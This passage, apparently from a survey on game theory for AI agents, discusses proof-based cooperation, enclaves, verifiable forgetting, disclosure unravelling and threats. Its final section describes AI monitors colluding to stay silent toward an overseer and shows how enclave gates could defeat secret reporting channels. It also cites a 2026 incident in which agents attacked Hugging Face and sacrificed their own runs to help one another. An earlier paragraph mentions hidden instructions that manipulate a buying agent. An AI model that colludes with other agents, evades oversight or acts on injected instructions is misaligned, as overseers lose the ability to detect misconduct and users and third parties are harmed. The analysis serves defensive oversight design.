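None of these experiments involved agents that verified a proof or a hardware report before acting. The attested services described earlier, such as Microsoft's confidential inference and Meta's private processing for WhatsApp, let a user check a server, but they do not show whether two agents with opposed interests cooperate more after checking each other.

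### A handshake for games where trust is the only obstacle

In some exchanges, A would share if it were sure that B would too. Suppose withholding while B shares brings A only 1.5 instead of 3, because the two datasets are worth more together. Mutual sharing is then an equilibrium even without proofs, but A should share only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will. Game theorists call this a *Stag Hunt*.

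In *Lean-Verified Handshake*, Ondras describes a wrapper program for such games. Every agent acts through the wrapper and first makes a binding statement that it will cooperate or defect. Ondras proved that stating "cooperate" is never worse than stating "defect" and is sometimes better. Mutual cooperation is also the only equilibrium of the resulting game for which no other equilibrium makes some player better off without making another worse off. The proof covers two-player games and some larger ones, and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step.

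The theorem assumes a truthful *oracle*, the component that reports what the agents have committed to. Ondras states this assumption formally and gives one example that meets it and one that fails it. Hardware attestation could serve as the oracle, but Ondras only sketches how. Lean rules out mistakes in the reasoning but doesn't reduce B's doubts about whether a report is genuine. The theorem also doesn't cover the dataset game, where A prefers to withhold even when it is certain that B will share.

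### Showing an invention and then forgetting it

So far, A and B have each known what the other's dataset is worth to them. But a buyer often has to see a dataset to know its value, which brings back Arrow's problem. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models an inventor who needs an investor. Suppose the invention is worth 0.8 with the investment and 0.4 to the inventor alone. If she shows it to the investor, he can use it without paying her. So she shows nothing and keeps 0.4, and the investor gets 0.

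In their proposal, each side sends an AI agent into an enclave. The inventor's agent discloses the invention, and the investor's agent can offer a price up to a fixed budget. If both agents accept, the enclave releases the invention and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. Stephenson and colleagues assume the agents split the added value equally. The investment adds 0.4 here, so the inventor gets 0.6 and the investor gets 0.2. The researchers prove that, with a secure enclave and agents that make no mistakes, full disclosure followed by a sale is the only equilibrium outcome.

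#### How secure is secure enough

To protect more valuable inventions, they split the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that *k* providers would have to collude to steal it. Let *p* be the probability that one provider's breach comes to light and *C* the penalty. Stealing an invention of value *ω* does not pay if

(1 − *p*)ᵏ × *ω*/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) × *C*.

With *p* = 10% and a penalty of $1 million, one provider can safely hold an invention worth up to about $111,000. Three providers can hold one worth up to $1.1 million, and five can hold one worth up to $3.5 million. An inventor with a more valuable secret would disclose only part of it.

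These limits depend on breaches being discovered. Someone who opens a server in private and copies its signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, may leave no trace others can see. If *p* is close to 0, the value the enclaves can protect is too. Splitting the secret protects it only while it stays split, and the agents have to read the invention to judge it. One enclave then holds all of it, unless the enclaves compute on shares.

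#### Agents that make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues also ask how accurate the agents have to be. Suppose inventions are worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the investor's agent should pay 60% of the value but errs by a random amount of up to *E* in either direction. The inventor's agent rejects underpayments, so deals go through only when the investor overpays, by *E*/2 on average. Without errors the investor earns an average of 0.2 per deal, so it starts losing money when *E* exceeds 0.4. Capping the budget at 0.6, the correct price of the most valuable invention, raises this limit to 0.6.

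Deliberate manipulation is harder to handle than random mistakes. If the inventor can mislead the investor's agent, for instance with instructions hidden in the invention's description, the agent might pay the full 0.6 every time for inventions worth 0.5 on average. The investor would then lose money on average, though the cap would limit the loss on each deal.

The inventor could instead prove only a few properties in zero knowledge. Stephenson and colleagues object that buyers may not know which properties to ask about. Their example is a buyer who learns that a product can lift 10,000 pounds, expects a forklift, and receives an elephant. Proving a property can also reveal too much, because a rival may benefit from knowing that something is possible. For this reason, they say, the Manhattan Project kept even the properties of its enrichment processes secret. In the dataset exchange, B may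 likewise not know what to ask about the quality of A's file, but the gate claim avoids this difficulty because it tells B the whole rule.

#### Forgetting as a commitment

An enclave that deletes what it has read lets an agent forget in a way that others can verify. *Conditional Recall* explores uses for this ability. A buyer could pay into escrow, inspect the information, and either keep it or forget it and get the money back. The seller could forget the information too, so that it cannot sell it again. In the dataset exchange, nothing stops A from reselling B's data. Verifiable forgetting would close that gap, but only if the data never leave the enclave. A *one-time program*, which runs once and then destroys its secrets, would let A's model answer one question from B's data without keeping a copy.

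In the example of the two countries, inspectors who could forget would offer another solution. Each side could examine the other's weapons, use what it learned to negotiate, and retain nothing that would help it plan an attack. The rival would have to reach an agreement before forgetting, and the first country would still have to trust the device that erases the inspectors' memories.

### Who gets the gains

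A proof can make an unfair rule as credible as a fair one. Suppose A moves first and proves that its gate shares with probability *s* if B shares, and never shares otherwise. B gets 3*s* − 1 by sharing and 0 by withholding, so B does better by sharing whenever *s* is above one third. With *s* = 0.34, A gets 2.66 and B gets 0.02. If B has meanwhile installed a gate that shares only with gates that always share, both get 0.

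DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem on conditional disclosure sets the upper limit on what such devices can achieve. It allows all of these divisions as long as each player gets at least its floor. B's best protection is to announce its minimum terms before A commits. A public standard can do this for everyone at once, because an agent that accepts only the standard gate cannot agree to worse terms afterwards.

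Measures of similarity can help here. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, in symmetric games like the dataset game, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets certain conditions. The most important condition is that no program looks more similar to a given program than an exact copy does. A player who gets less than its opponent could then do better by copying the opponent's program. In their training runs, the two players' final scores differed by only 0.04 on average.

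Budgets and forgetting can also change how the gains are divided. In the invention example, suppose the investor proves that its agent cannot pay more than 0.45. An inventor whose invention is worth 0.8 with the investment and 0.4 without it will accept 0.45 instead of the 0.6 she would otherwise get. If the value with the investment is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the investor's average profit rises from 0.125 to 0.135, but the most valuable tenth of inventions go unsold. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that inventors could respond by disclosing only part of the invention or by insisting on seeing the budget first.

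*Conditional Recall* describes a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The product's value to the customer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first sale, he charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. Customers who value the product at less than 0.6 wait, and he earns 0.45 on average over the two days. If he provably forgets who bought, he can charge 0.5 on both days and earn 0.5. The customer's average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, so in this case forgetting helps the shopkeeper and hurts the customer.

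### What a refusal reveals

When proofs are easy to produce, the unravelling described earlier can force almost everyone to disclose, as Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981. Suppose the share of accurate records in a seller's dataset is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and a buyer pays $1 for each percentage point it expects. If nobody proves anything, the buyer pays $50, so sellers with more than 50% accurate records do better by proving it. The remaining sellers average 25%, so the buyer pays them $25, and those above 25% then do better by proving their accuracy too. This continues until only the worst seller is silent.

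This helps B with the gate claim, because an agent that intends to withhold cannot prove that it runs the gate, and B can treat a refusal to prove it as evidence of that intent. But when an owner has good reason to hide a fact, such as a reservation price, the same kind of inference makes a voluntary proof compulsory in practice.

Unravelling stops early if proofs are costly or some sellers have innocent reasons for staying silent. If a proof costs $10, sellers below 20% stay silent. The buyer pays about $41 for unproved data if half of the sellers cannot prove anything, but only about $24 if a tenth cannot. Owners who value privacy therefore face more pressure to prove as the tools spread.

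*Conditional Recall* points out that the unravelling results assume nobody can take back a disclosure, and suggests that verifiable deletion could change how much people disclose. B could also limit unravelling by using a public gate that accepts only a fixed list of claims. If the gate ignores all other proofs, A loses nothing in that exchange by withholding them.

### Threats

A gate can enforce a threat as well as a promise. Suppose A holds a document whose publication would cost B 10 and cost A 1. Without a commitment, B can refuse to pay, because publishing afterwards would only hurt A. If A proves that its gate will publish the document unless B pays 9, B is better off paying.

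B can defend itself by proving in advance that a gate controls its money and never pays such demands. A would then lose 1 and gain nothing by making the threat. But if both commit at the same moment, the document comes out and both lose. B's gate also needs an exact rule for telling threats from ordinary offers, which may be hard to write. B could instead follow a simpler rule and never check unsolicited proofs, since A has little reason to build a gate that B will never examine.

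Forgetting can also weaken threats. In another example from *Conditional Recall*, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little. Some gangs are reckless, and a calculating gang imitates them so that later victims will pay. If only one owner forgets the past, nothing changes, because the gang still needs to protect its reputation with the others. If all the owners visibly forget together, the calculating gang has no reputation to protect and accepts low offers. This works only against threats that depend on reputation. If the gang had put its threat behind a gate, the owners could verify it again after forgetting, and it would be as credible as before.

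### Cooperation at someone else's expense

A and B's cooperation can harm a third party, as it harmed whoever collected the two firms' bids in the earlier auction example. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against their own users, and that widespread similarity could cause many agents to fail in the same way at once, for example in financial markets.

Duclaux and colleagues focus mainly on AI systems that are meant to check each other's work. Suppose an overseer rewards A for reporting B's misconduct, and B for reporting A's. Each does better by reporting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. A gate that stays silent if the other stays silent would keep both from being reported to the overseer. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that designers should control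 how much such agents can learn about each other.

Limiting general transparency may not stop agents from colluding, because a narrow proof can support cooperation while revealing little. The overseer could instead give each agent a secret way to report the other. By the theorem on undetectable deviations, a pact of silence fails if even one agent can report without the other knowing. The agents might respond by proving that a gate controls everything they send, including secret reports. To prevent this, the overseer should keep them from running programs in enclaves of their own choosing.

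This defence assumes that each agent would rather report than stay silent. Duclaux and colleagues cite accounts by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, although this seemed individually irrational. Agents that already behave this way may not need proofs to collude, and a private reporting channel would not tempt them to report the others.
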